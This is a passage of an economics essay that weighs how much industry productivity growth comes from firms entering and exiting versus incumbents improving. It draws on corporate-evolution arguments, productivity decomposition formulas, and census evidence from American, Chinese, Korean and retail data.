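Even if individual firms get stuck, a series of firms could keep improving if each started where the last one stopped. In biology, selection builds complicated organs this way. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that competition for limited resources is not enough to produce this, and listed what it requires:

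- the things in question replicate;
- their characteristics vary substantially;
- their rates of reproduction vary substantially;
- the same characteristics go on being associated with more reproduction;
- offspring inherit characteristics accurately over many generations;
- newborns frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population;
- all of this stays true through many generations.

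Companies vary, compete and die, and they sometimes produce other companies. Yudkowsky thought they mainly lacked the accurate inheritance and the number of generations that evolution requires. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive cannot be copied, whereas DNA copies itself with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Yudkowsky estimated that companies would have had ten generations at most, even if they copied themselves perfectly.

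Poor copying limits how much improvement selection can accumulate. Suppose that selection adds one unit of improvement in every generation and that offspring keep a fraction f of their parents' total. The total can never exceed 1/(1 − f). This limit is four generations' worth of improvement if offspring keep three quarters of the total, and 100 generations' worth if they keep 99%.

Yudkowsky also compared how much information selection and human designers supply. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. If half of all firms fail a test, passing it provides at most one bit about how to design a firm. If nine in ten fail, passing provides at most 3.3 bits (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). The complex features of a company take hundreds of bits to specify. Biological mutations are random, so selection has to supply all of the design, whereas in business bankruptcy adds a handful of bits to designs that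 people have already worked out in detail.

This argument is persuasive about where good designs come from, but it does not establish whether the designers work for old firms or new ones. It therefore cannot show how much improvement comes from replacing firms.

The essayist Gwern reached a similar view in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which observes that companies vary and face selection but do not replicate. If they did, descendants of the best company of fifty years ago might by now run every industry. But a new company set up by a large one may have none of what made its parent good. A company may even fail to copy itself from one decade to the next, which Gwern offers as a reason for corporate ageing. Hannan and Freeman give nearly the opposite explanation, that old organizations are rigid because they reproduce themselves so well. Both explanations could apply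 to a firm that kept its forms and procedures but lost the people who knew what they were for.

Gwern argues that bankruptcy is a check on managers, who use forecasts, plans and orders to make decisions quickly but may be pursuing the wrong goal. He borrows the term "loss" from machine learning, where it means a score of how badly something is doing, and calls the score managers use an inner loss. Bankruptcy is an outer loss, which is slow and expensive to learn from but depends on what actually happens to the firm. A firm makes millions or billions of decisions and gets one bit of feedback, whether it survived, so nobody can tell from the result which decisions were mistakes. Over many firms, good decisions should still be more common among the survivors.

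A firm that cannot go bankrupt lacks this check. A telephone monopoly that judged itself by how many calls its staff answered could get steadily better at answering calls while its repairs got worse. It could still check its work by counting faults on the line or asking its customers, which would give it much more than the one bit of information that bankruptcy provides.

### When survivors are lucky

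Survival is a poor guide to what works if it depends heavily on luck. Denrell and colleagues used a simulation of 50 firms to show how misleading it can be. Each firm has a skill of either 1 or 0, with equal chances, and its performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck that it keeps for life. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%.

If luck follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck has a long tail, so that extreme values are fairly common, the share rises at first and then falls back almost to the original half. The performance needed to survive goes up as the worst firms leave, so we can explain the difference by calculating what share of the firms above a given level are skilled. The table does this for the two distributions from the simulation, a normal distribution with variance 1 and a t-distribution with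 one degree of freedom.

| Performance needed to survive | Skilled share with normal luck | Skilled share with long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 53% |

If luck is normally distributed, an unskilled firm almost never reaches 3, so nearly every firm that does is skilled. If luck has a long tail, a firm needs enormous luck to reach 10 whether or not it is skilled, so one extra unit of skill hardly matters.

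The problem disappears when firms draw new luck in every period, because a survivor has then passed many separate tests. It comes back if luck builds up from year to year and selection is severe enough. In real industries, persistent luck might be a good location or an early contract that brought in others. The model shows that the oldest firms can be the wrong ones to imitate. Their performance really is high, but much of it comes from luck that other firms can't copy. The model doesn't show how common persistent luck is, and it leaves out learning and inheritance.

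### What firms pass on

Companies have more offspring than Yudkowsky's argument might suggest. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) defines a spinoff as a firm started by employees of an existing company in the same industry. Around 20% of entrants in the industries it reviews were spinoffs, and these performed well. Of the 725 firms that entered the American car industry from 1895 to 1966, the early leaders Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick produced the most spinoffs. Thirteen spinoffs went on to make leading cars, and 11 of them descended from those four firms or from General Motors, which grew out of Buick. In hard disk drives, too, firms with better products had more spinoffs, and those spinoffs had better products.

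Successful firms therefore produce more spinoffs, and those spinoffs do better. Employees may learn from good employers, or good employers may attract people who would have succeeded anyway. Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital*, credited Detroit's dominance to four early firms and their many spinoffs. *Scaling Production* disputes this, arguing that some of the key firms may not have been spinoffs and that Klepper looked at how long firms lasted but ignored how many cars they made. The quality that firms pass on may also have little to do with invention. *Heritage and Firm Survival* reports that among German carmakers from 1886 to 1939, spinoffs from long-lived firms survived better than spinoffs from innovative ones.

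The founders of leading spinoffs often left their employers to do something those employers had refused to do. Nine of the 13 leading car spinoffs began with a disagreement about which cars to build or how to run the firm. In five of eight laser spinoffs that researchers examined closely, the founders left to develop a technology they had worked on and their employer had dropped. Clayton Christensen found the same pattern when he interviewed disk drive executives. Engineers at leading companies built prototypes of smaller drives, but their employers lost interest when existing customers did, and some of the engineers left to make the drives themselves.

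The old disk drive firms could evidently still invent, but they failed to act on their inventions, whether because they feared losing existing sales, as in Igami's estimates, or because they misjudged the market. Klepper and Thompson doubt that lost sales were the main reason in most industries, since employees would have understood that motive and been less frustrated. Another study of disk drives found that experienced firms were more likely to enter new markets, so old firms were not always slow.

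Spinoffs thus inherit knowledge but deliberately change their parents' plans. This can be a good way to make progress, but it is very different from accurate copying. The generations are also long. Car and laser firms produced spinoffs at the highest rate at about age 14, which allows about seven generations in a century. About four in five entrants have no parent in the industry.

Franchising comes much closer to replication. A franchisor supplies a manual, training and approved suppliers, so a restaurant in a new town works almost exactly like the others. Retail chains spread their methods similarly when they open branches. Gwern's point that companies cannot copy themselves holds better for whole companies than for simple operations that a head office can write down. However, these copies are establishments rather than whole companies, and head office decides what to change in the next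 version. Copying spreads an improvement only after a manager or an engineer has thought of it.

Firms can also imitate one another without reproducing. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, George Weinberg objected that other companies were likely to copy a successful idea. Another reader replied with the example of statistical quality control. W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it to American manufacturers since the 1930s, but the reader said that few companies had adopted it, even after the creation of a national quality award in 1987. Weinberg then changed "likely" to "conceivably".

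Management habits may be the hardest thing to imitate, since a firm can buy a better machine far more easily than adopt a rival's culture. Gwern writes that the average company looks little more efficient than one of 50 years ago, particularly if we leave out gains from new technology. But those gains are a large part of the improvement that accumulates. When a firm closes, its machines, patents and trained staff remain, and the next firm can use them. Improvements can therefore build up across successive firms that inherit very little from one another as organizations. An old firm can also buy the same machines and hire the same people, so this accumulation doesn't require that new firms replace old ones.

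## Productivity accounts that separate surviving, entering and exiting firms

To measure how much of an industry's improvement comes from replacement, economists follow its factories or shops from one census to the next. Survivors are open at both dates, entrants only at the later one, and exiting units only at the earlier one. The dates are usually five or ten years apart, so an entrant may be almost that old. Most of these studies follow establishments rather than firms, and the difference matters a great deal in retail.

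### Three formulas and one example

Suppose an industry has three firms. A improves, B stays as it was, and a new firm, D, takes the place of C.

| Firm | Share before | Productivity before | Share after | Productivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 0.3 | 8 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 0.2 | 10 |

Average productivity rises from 8.4 to 9.9, a gain of 1.5. The most widely used formula for dividing up such a gain comes from Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, and economists call it FHK. In the notation of Price's equation, with s for market share and the subscripts 0 and 1 for the start and end of the period, it reads:

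ΔZ = Σ_C s₀Δz + Σ_C (z₀ − Z₀)Δs + Σ_C ΔsΔz + Σ_N s₁(z₁ − Z₀) − Σ_X s₀(z₀ − Z₀)

The sums Σ_C, Σ_N and Σ_X are taken over surviving, entering and exiting firms, respectively. The within term, s₀Δz, measures survivors' improvements, weighted by their starting shares. The between term, (z₀ − Z₀)Δs, is positive when survivors that began above the industry's starting average, Z₀, gain share. The cross term, ΔsΔz, is positive when survivors that improve also gain share. The entry and exit terms compare entrants and exiting firms with Z₀.

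In the example, no survivor changes its share, so the between and cross terms are zero. A's improvement contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. D's entry contributes 0.2 × (10 − 8.4) = 0.32, and C's exit contributes 0.2 × (8.4 − 5) = 0.68.

Foster and colleagues also used a version of a formula by the economists Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev, which averages everything over the two dates. A bar marks such an average:

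ΔZ = Σ_C s̄Δz + Σ_C (z̄ − Z̄)Δs + Σ_N s₁(z₁ − Z̄) − Σ_X s₀(z₀ − Z̄)

Averaging splits the cross term equally between the other two survivor terms, so it no longer appears separately. The decomposition now compares entrants and exiting firms with Z̄, which is 9.15 in the example, halfway between 8.4 and 9.9.

Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, proposed comparing entrants and exiting firms with the survivors at the same date:

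ΔZ = Δm + Δcov + S_N(Z_N1 − Z_C1) + S_X(Z_C0 − Z_X0)

S_N is the entrants' combined share at the end, and S_X is the exiting firms' combined share at the start. Z_N1 is the average productivity of entrants at the end, Z_C0 and Z_C1 are the survivors' averages at the start and end, and Z_X0 is the exiting firms' average at the start. The survivors' average equals m + cov, where m is their unweighted mean and cov is larger when the more productive survivors have more of the market. The average for A and B rose from 9.25 to 9.875.

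| Part of the gain | FHK | Griliches and Regev | Melitz and Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Entry of D | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.025 |
| Exit of C | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Reference for D | 8.4 | 9.15 | 9.875 |
| Reference for C | 8.4 | 9.15 | 9.25 |
| Net entry as a share of the gain | 67% | 67% | 58% |

D's productivity is 10 in every column, but the benchmark it is compared with rises from left to right. FHK compares D's productivity at the end of the period with the industry average at the start, so D is credited for exceeding an average that A has since raised. Melitz and Polanec compare D with A and B at the end of the period, when D is barely ahead of them.

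Net entry, the sum of entry and exit, is the same under FHK and under Griliches and Regev because C and D have equal shares, so raising the reference lowers D's contribution as much as it raises C's. Melitz and Polanec's net entry is smaller because their method is equivalent to a different assumption about how C would have performed if it had stayed open. If C had remained at 5, replacing it with D added 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1.0, the FHK figure. If C had improved by 0.625, the survivors' average, replacing it added only 0.2 × (10 − 5.625) = 0.875, the Melitz and Polanec figure. Nobody can observe what a closed firm would have done, so neither figure is simply the correct one.

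In Melitz and Polanec's formula, the survivors' 0.625 is made up of a 0.5 rise in the simple mean and a 0.125 rise in cov. Economists often call the rise in cov reallocation, but no market share moved between A and B here. Cov rose because the firm that improved was the larger of the two.

### American factories

Foster and colleagues applied the first two formulas to the US Census of Manufactures, which covers individual plants. From 1977 to 1987, TFP in the average industry rose by about 10%. Net entry accounted for 26% of that rise under the FHK formula and 25% under the Griliches and Regev formula. An entrant here is any plant that opened during the decade.

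They called net entry's contribution disproportionate because entrants made only 21% of output in 1987 and the plants that closed had made only 22% in 1977. If plants had opened and closed at random, net entry's share of growth would have been close to these output shares. It was only about four percentage points higher. The gap is somewhat larger for output per hour, where net entry accounts for 29% of growth.

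Their averages also allow a rough calculation with Melitz and Polanec's reference points. With survivors' TFP in 1977 set at 1.00, the plants that would later close averaged 0.96. By 1987, survivors had reached 1.10 and entrants 1.09. If the closed plants' TFP would have stayed at 0.96, replacing them raised TFP by 0.13 on about a fifth of output, which gives the published 26% of growth from net entry. If their TFP would have risen as much as survivors' did, the gain on that fifth was only 0.03, and net entry accounts for about 6% of growth. Rounding could move the 6% by several points, which is far too little to explain the gap. The same calculation for output per hour lowers net entry's share from 29% to about 11%.

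The higher figure seems more reliable if exiting plants were stuck with old equipment, and the lower one if they were ordinary plants that failed by chance. Exiting plants were only 4% less productive than survivors in TFP but 17% less productive in output per hour, so they may have had less machinery per worker rather than worse methods. Melitz and Polanec's 2012 working paper found that older formulas misstated the contribution of entry and exit to productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000 by up to 10 percentage points.

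The results for surviving American plants vary even more with the choice of productivity measure and weights. Under FHK with plants weighted by output, the within term was 48% of TFP growth and the cross term 34%. For output per hour with plants weighted by hours worked, the within term was 77% and the cross term −14%. Errors in the data could produce this pattern. If a plant overstates its output, its productivity and market share both look too high, which makes the cross term too large. If it overstates its hours, its share of hours looks too high and its productivity too low, which makes the cross term too small.

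However, some of the negative cross term was real. American steel companies were closing or shrinking large mills in these years, and small "mini-mills" were taking over part of their business. The average steelworker worked in a plant with 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Many surviving mills raised productivity by cutting jobs, so the plants that improved lost share of the industry's hours. The within term was 93% of the steel industry's growth in output per hour, and the cross term was −23%.

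### How the length of the period changes the answer

Net entry's share of productivity growth also rises with the length of the period measured, because more plants open or close over a longer period. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, calculates this effect in a model economy that grows steadily. Net entry accounts for 25% of productivity growth over five years, 41% over ten and 54% over fifteen, even though only the length of the period differs.

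In American data, too, net entry's share is larger when growth is measured over a longer period. Foster and colleagues found that net entry accounted for 25% of productivity growth in 1977–82 and 14% in 1982–87. Weighted by the growth in each period, those shares average about 17%, compared with 26% for the decade measured as a whole.

Part of the increase comes from plants improving after they open. Plants that entered between 1972 and 1977 and survived to 1987 began with TFP 1.7% below that of older plants and ended 1.8% above it. An account that starts in 1972 and ends in 1987 would count all of that gain as entry, even though it happened inside existing plants and is therefore classed here as improvement by individual firms or plants. Foster and colleagues call this learning, and they also found selection, in which the worst entrants close within a few years and raise the average of those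 that remain.

The share of productivity growth attributed to net entry means little without the period over which it was measured. It also does little to show whether improvement comes from replacing firms or from firms improving themselves. In a ten-year comparison, a new plant that spends nine years improving looks the same as one that opens with better machinery and never improves.

### Why China's share is so much higher

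Brandt, Van Biesebroeck and Zhang (2012), in *Creative accounting or creative destruction?*, found that net entry accounted for over two thirds of TFP growth in Chinese manufacturing from 1998 to 2007. Asturias and colleagues cite this share as 72% and compare it with an average of 25% for the United States over the three five-year periods from 1977 to 1992. Both figures use the FHK decomposition, so the formula does not explain the gap.

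Some of the gap comes from the length of the period. Asturias and colleagues used their model to convert results for periods of other lengths into five-year equivalents, and got 58% for China in 1998–2001 and 54% in 2001–07. The Chinese figures also follow firms, while the American ones follow plants. The estimate also depends on how researchers measure productivity, since an earlier version by Brandt and colleagues (2009) put the contribution at roughly half. A gap of about two to one probably remains.

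Asturias and colleagues tested whether the contribution of entry and exit to productivity growth is related to how fast an economy grows. They applied the Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan (FHK) decomposition to plants in Chile and South Korea, which both grew quickly in the 1990s and more slowly later. They counted only plants with at least ten workers and defined an entrant as a plant present at the end of the period but not at the start.

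| Country and period | Annual growth in GDP per working-age person | Net entry's share of productivity growth | Entrants' productivity compared with the industry average at the start | Exiting plants' productivity compared with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1995–98 | 4.0% | 50% | +28.1% | −5.7% |
| Chile, 2001–06 | 2.7% | 23% | +6.8% | +0.9% |
| South Korea, 1992–97 | 6.1% | 48% | +15.0% | −10.5% |
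| South Korea, 2001–06 | 4.3% | 37% | +7.3% | −18.9% |
| South Korea, 2009–14 | 3.0% | 25% | −2.4% | −10.5% |

The Chilean figures for 1995–98 are adjusted to five-year equivalents. Before that adjustment, net entry accounted for 36% of productivity growth over the three years. A plant that grows from nine workers to ten counts as an entrant in these data, but the results hardly changed when Asturias and colleagues tried other size limits. When they combined their results with those of earlier studies, net entry averaged 22% of productivity growth in nine periods of slow growth, including some in Japan, Portugal and the United Kingdom, and 47% in seven periods when GDP per working-age person grew by at least 4% a year.

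During the fast periods, entrants were further ahead of the starting average productivity and the plants that closed tended to be further behind it, but entrants did not take consistently larger market shares. Asturias and colleagues explain this with a model in which bad policy holds an economy below its potential. When they removed a high cost of setting up firms in the model, GDP growth rose from 2% to 4.6% a year for five years, and net entry's share of productivity growth rose from 25% to 60%. The lower cost led more people to start firms, and the added competition meant a firm had to be more productive than before to survive. A reform that improved every firm equally would not produce this pattern, because it would help incumbents as much as entrants.

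This explanation is plausible for countries that are catching up with the best technology abroad, because a new Korean factory could buy machines already in use elsewhere. It explains less about countries at the frontier. Within the United States, the relationship is reversed, with net entry's share rising from 14% in the fast-growing years from 1982 to 1987 to 35% in the slower period from 1987 to 1992. Foster and colleagues found more generally that this share rises in downturns, when surviving factories probably run below capacity and show little improvement.

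If survivors are used as the reference, a rough calculation from the Korean averages lowers the three shares from 48%, 37% and 25% to about 16%, 12% and slightly below zero. The ranking is unchanged, and Asturias and colleagues report that the link between fast growth and net entry also holds under Melitz and Polanec's formula. But the claim that replacement accounted for nearly half of Korea's growth depends on assuming that the plants that closed would not have improved.

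Incumbents can improve quickly even where net entry accounts for a large share of productivity growth. Brandt and colleagues estimated that Chinese incumbents raised their own TFP by 2.85% a year, among the highest rates found in any country and nearly three times the growth of American manufacturing TFP from 1977 to 1987. In South Korea, where productivity grew faster in 1992–97 than in 2009–14, survivors' contribution to growth fell from about 10 percentage points in the first period to about 6 in the second, while net entry's fell from about 9 to 2.

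### New shops that belonged to old companies

The strongest result in favour of replacement comes from American retail. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2002), in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, followed about 1.5 million retail establishments from 1987 to 1997. Retail productivity, measured as inflation-adjusted sales per hour worked, rose by 11.4%, and net entry accounted for 98% of this growth under the FHK method.

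Retail has far more turnover than manufacturing. Over the decade, 84% of the jobs added by new or growing shops were in new shops, and 82% of the jobs lost by shrinking or closing shops were in shops that closed. The same economists had found that net entry accounted for virtually all productivity growth in American car repair shops, so the pattern may extend to other services.

But a new shop may belong to an existing firm. Foster and colleagues linked each shop to its owner and measured its productivity relative to that of surviving shops in 1987, which they set at 100.

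| Group of shops | Relative productivity |
|---|---|
| Survivors in 1997 | 101 |
| New shops of existing firms | 111 |
| New shops of new firms | 93 |
| Closed shops of surviving firms | 89 |
| Closed shops of firms that disappeared | 75 |

New branches of existing firms contributed 37% of the sector's productivity growth, and new firms contributed 17%. The exit of whole firms contributed 42%, and branch closures by surviving firms only 3%. In the published version, *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan stress the gap between the unproductive single shops that closed and the productive branches that large national chains opened. Typically, therefore, a chain store replaced an independent shop.

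This is creative destruction, but the firm that gained was often an incumbent. It is also how a large firm improves, since better new branches raise a chain's average productivity even if its old ones never change.

The chains' new shops also kept improving. Those that opened between 1987 and 1992 and survived were 10% more productive than older shops in 1992 and 15% more productive in 1997. Surviving shops of new firms stayed about 4% behind. Chains may do better because they can try something in one branch and then use it in others.

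Only part of the replacement took place inside firms. The 2002 abstract says that much of the reallocation between shops happened within firms, but only about a fifth of the job reallocation beyond what net growth required was within firms. Chains shifted the opening of new shops to existing firms, but most closures still took whole firms out of business, and those exits produced most of the gain from closures.

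### Retail after the chains had spread

Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, extended the American retail account to 2017. They used a newer definition of the industry and weighted shops by output rather than hours, so their figures for the first decade differ from the earlier ones. The table shows their results converted into shares of the growth in output per hour.

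| Source of growth | 1987–97 | 1997–2007 | 2007–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops open at both dates | 20% | 42% | 43% |
| New shops of existing firms | 43% | 40% | 25% |
| New shops of new firms | 10% | 4% | −8% |
| Closed shops of surviving firms | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Closed shops of firms that disappeared | 24% | 11% | 37% |

Continuing shops accounted for 43% of retail productivity growth in 2007–17, exit for 39% and entry for 18%. Smith and colleagues conclude that continuing shops had become the most important driver, which is true if entry and exit are counted separately, but together those two still account for 57%. The share from continuing shops rose mainly in the second decade, when national chains made their existing shops 26% more productive on average.

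Grouping the same figures by firm instead of by shop changes the results much more. Firms that existed throughout accounted for about two thirds of growth in the first decade, more than four fifths in the second and about 70% in the third, counting the shops they kept, opened and closed. New firms never contributed more than about a tenth, and by the last decade their shops were less productive than the industry's starting average, so their entry lowered measured growth.

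Retail growth slowed to 1.2% a year in the last decade, from 3% in the decade before. Continuing shops had a larger share of the growth even though their contribution fell from about 1.25 percentage points a year to 0.5. The contribution of new shops fell further, from 1.3 points to 0.2. There may be less to gain from building more branches once good chains cover the country, but the recession after 2007 makes this hard to judge.

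### How strongly markets select among survivors

Replacement can also work gradually, with better firms gaining customers from worse ones that stay open. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, measured this for 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They applied a formula like Griliches and Regev's to surviving firms, one year at a time, using output per worker and employment shares.

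Improvement within firms accounted for nearly all the productivity growth. In the median industry, shifts of employment between firms contributed 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany. Selection was no stronger in the more lightly regulated British and American markets than in the French one.

A weakness of this test is that a firm that becomes more productive by cutting its workforce loses employment share, as the steel mills did. Dosi and colleagues therefore also examined whether productivity predicted a firm's sales growth. Differences in productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in sales growth in the median industry, depending on the country. Almost all of this came from changes in a firm's productivity rather than its level, so a firm that had long been twice as productive as its rivals did not generally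 grow faster.

That is hard to reconcile with most theories of selection, including Nelson and Winter's, in which better firms steadily displace worse ones. Even the 14–19% may be too high. When orders rise, a firm can often produce more with the same workers, so sales growth can raise measured productivity. Dosi and colleagues acknowledge that reverse causation and omitted influences would probably exaggerate the link between productivity and growth.

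Their evidence on selection is also incomplete. They could not distinguish firms that closed from firms with missing records, so they left out entry and exit. The American firms were all listed on stock exchanges. Seven years may also be too short for customers to abandon an inefficient manufacturer.

Closure responds more clearly to productivity levels. In Foster and colleagues' retail data, 70% of the shops in the least productive fifth in 1987 had closed by 1997, compared with 39% in the most productive fifth. Survival is still a noisy measure of quality, because many of the most productive shops also closed. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed American firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years and also found that less productive firms were more likely to close. But productivity explained only a modest part of the differences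 in survival, and profitability had no significant effect.

Studies that use Melitz and Polanec's approach can give a different impression. Melitz and Polanec found that reallocation among surviving firms in Slovenia contributed much more than older formulas suggested. The country had recently left socialism and may well have had many poorly allocated resources to move. The formula may also contribute to the result, since it can count a large firm's improvement as reallocation even when firms' shares stay the same, as with A and B.

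Reallocation can also lower productivity. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (Yasin, 2025) extended Melitz and Polanec's formula to separate industry leaders from other firms in Indonesian manufacturing between 2001 and 2015. Productivity grew overall, but reallocation among surviving firms reduced it, mainly because of domestic leaders. The leaders held more than 76% of the market and were more efficient than other firms, but their productivity grew more slowly. Yasin suggests they may have innovated little or adopted new technology slowly. Other firms tended to be more productive where leaders were more prominent, so the leaders may have helped their suppliers, customers and rivals to improve.

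### Gaps that competition leaves open

Productivity differs widely between firms in the same industry, which suggests that markets don't quickly move business to the best producers. Dosi and colleagues found that a British manufacturer one standard deviation above its industry's average produced more than three times as much per worker as one a standard deviation below it. In American retail, a shop at the 75th percentile of its industry sold about 77% more per hour of work than one at the 25th, and the gap hardly changed between 1987 and 1997.

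The same establishments also tend to stay ahead. Of the shops in the most productive fifth in 1987, 26.5% were still in the top fifth ten years later and 4.9% had fallen to the bottom. Of the leaders that survived, about 44% kept their place, compared with the 20% expected if rankings were random. Foster and colleagues report similar persistence in manufacturing, although a plant's productivity growth is much less stable than its productivity level. A plant that improves unusually fast in one period often falls back in the next.

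Productivity differs so much between firms that selection among survivors could contribute this little to productivity growth only if a firm's growth is weakly related to its productivity. In nearly every industry, some firms use better practices than the average firm, and competition spreads those practices slowly.

Smith and colleagues found that the productivity gap among retail shops grew from 1987 to 2017 when all shops were weighted equally, but shrank when larger shops were given more weight. National chains seem to have made most of retail more uniform, while many small shops remained far behind or far ahead. In 2017, 36% of single-shop firms were among the most productive 40%. Some of these may owe their lead to a good location or an unusual product.

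### What the accounts cannot establish

A model by Asturias and colleagues shows that accounts of this kind do not identify causes. They compared two reforms, one that lowered the cost of entry and one that removed barriers keeping new firms from using the best technology. GDP growth and net entry's share of productivity growth were almost identical in the two cases. But when entry became cheaper, more firms entered and this raised productivity, whereas when technology became easier to adopt, productivity rose and this made it worthwhile for more firms to enter. An economist with only the accounts could not tell the reforms apart. The number of people who tried to start a firm would differ, but statistical offices do not count those who gave up before opening.

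The model in Asturias and colleagues' paper also shows that firms' accounting share of growth can differ greatly from their causal contribution. When the economy grows steadily, net entry's FHK share is 25%, and survivors account for the other 75%. Yet long-run growth in the model depends entirely on improvement in the ideas available to new firms. Existing firms improve too, but those that fall behind eventually close, and long-run growth would stop if new firms' ideas stopped improving. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence that real economies work this way, but it does show that survivors can have a 75% share even when they could not sustain growth alone.

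Like Price's equation, the accounts also don't show how much surviving firms improved because of pressure from rivals. Foster and colleagues mention a 2001 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, which attributed much of the technological change in American retail to Wal-Mart because other chains adopted its methods under pressure. In the accounts, gains at those chains' existing shops would count as the chains' own improvement. The effect of threatened entry is even harder to detect, because if an incumbent improves enough to deter every rival, the account records no entry. Measuring these effects requires comparing firms that faced new competition with similar firms that did not.

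Productivity accounts can also overstate the contribution of entry, because they attribute an entrant's productivity to entry even if it copied methods that incumbents developed or bought its best machines from an incumbent in another industry.

Prices also complicate these accounts, because statistical offices usually record a business's sales in money rather than physical units. Suppose two factories each have ten workers and make 100 shirts a day, but one charges $20 a shirt and the other $10. If their sales are adjusted by the same industry price index, the first factory looks twice as productive. That is right if its shirts are twice as good, but wrong if it can charge more only because it has no competitors nearby. A new factory that charges little to attract customers will look less productive than it is, so the accounts will understate the contribution of entry.

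Foster and colleagues tested how serious this might be for retail by simulating shops with different levels of demand and technology. Measured productivity had a correlation of 0.80 with true productivity, which is fairly reassuring. But it also had a correlation of 0.80 with demand, while the correlation between true productivity and demand was 0.15. A shop can therefore appear productive because it is on a busy street, even if it is not well run.

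Productivity accounts may leave out improvements in quality entirely. American grocery stores adopted barcode scanners and self-checkout machines, yet Smith and colleagues measured almost no growth in the stores' productivity over thirty years. Perhaps the machines saved little work, or perhaps the stores used the savings to offer customers something that sales figures don't capture. Dollar stores, by contrast, may look productive partly because they put less effort into making shopping pleasant. If a new kind of shop or product is much better than the old one and the price index misses the difference, the gain is missing from both total productivity growth and the entrants' share of it.

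## Estimates of growth by type of innovation and age of firm

A surviving firm can become more productive by improving its own product or by taking over a rival's, and productivity accounts do not separate the two. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, tried to separate them for most of the American private economy using data on how many workers firms gained and lost. A study of patents, the more familiar evidence of innovation, would mostly miss shops, restaurants and hotels. Manufacturing accounts for 64% of American patenting but 10% of GDP, according to the economist Adhami.

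### Inferring innovation from job flows

Garcia-Macia and colleagues assume that better products attract more buyers and so need more workers. In their model, the number of workers who make a product is proportional to the cube of its quality. They estimate that the average improvement in 1983–93 raised a product's quality by 7.5%, and therefore its employment by about 24%, since 1.075³ ≈ 1.24.

Suppose two firms each make one product with 100 workers, and nothing else in the economy changes. If the first firm improves its own product by 7.5%, it grows to 124 workers. If it instead improves the second firm's product by 7.5% and takes it over, it grows to 224 workers and the second firm closes. Productivity rises equally in both cases, but the takeover creates 124 jobs and destroys 100, while the own-product improvement creates 24. Large changes in employment therefore point to creative destruction,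 and small ones to own-product improvement.

If firms innovated only by taking over other firms' products, most growing firms would at least double in size, and large firms would almost never close, because they would have to lose all their products at once. If firms only improved their own products, none would close or lose more than about a quarter of its workers in five years. The real economy lies between these extremes. About 8% of small firms and 6% of large ones closed each year, and firms that grew less than threefold over five years created about a third of new jobs.

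Garcia-Macia and colleagues simulated an economy and adjusted how often each type of innovation happened until the simulated firms resembled real ones. They compared the two on ten measures, including job creation, job destruction and the share of workers in entrants, which they define as firms less than five years old. Growth in the model is the sum of three gains minus one loss:

- the rate at which new products appear, multiplied by their quality relative to existing products;
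- the share of products that their owners improve, multiplied by the average gain from an improvement;
- the share of products that other firms take over, multiplied by the same average gain;
- minus the quality lost when obsolete products disappear.

In a typical five-year period between 1983 and 1993, owners improved 69.1% of products and other firms took over the remaining 30.9%. Each improvement was worth 0.244 in the model's cubed units, so improvements by owners added 0.169 and those by other firms added 0.075. New products equal to 11.8% of the existing number, with a relative quality of 0.31, added 0.037. The loss from obsolete products was negligible. The total is 0.281, and the cube root of 1.281 is 1.086, so growth was 8.6% over five years, or 1.66% a year.

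| Share of productivity growth | 1983–93 | 1993–2003 | 2003–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-product improvement | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Creative destruction by entrants | 19.1% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| Creative destruction by other incumbents | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| New products, all from entrants | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| **All creative destruction** | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| **All entrants** | 32.5% | 23.0% | 20.8% |

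Creative destruction includes incumbents taking markets from other firms, which made up almost half of it in 1993–2003. The total for entrants includes new products that took no market from other firms. Creative destruction by entrants is the closest measure of growth from new firms displacing old ones, and it never reached a fifth of total growth.

Incumbents' improvements to their own products added 0.98 percentage points a year to productivity in 1983–93 and 0.96 in 2003–13. Their share of growth rose because the other sources shrank as fewer new firms started. The contribution of creative destruction fell from 0.46 points a year to 0.30 and that of new products from 0.22 to 0.06. These two declines account for nearly all of the slowdown.

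### Establishments as products

In *Innovative Growth Accounting*, Klenow and Li (2020) used the same census data but followed individual establishments, treating each as one product. For establishments that stayed open, they inferred how much the owner had improved the product from the change in the establishment's share of employment. They treated a new establishment as either a new product or a takeover of an existing product.

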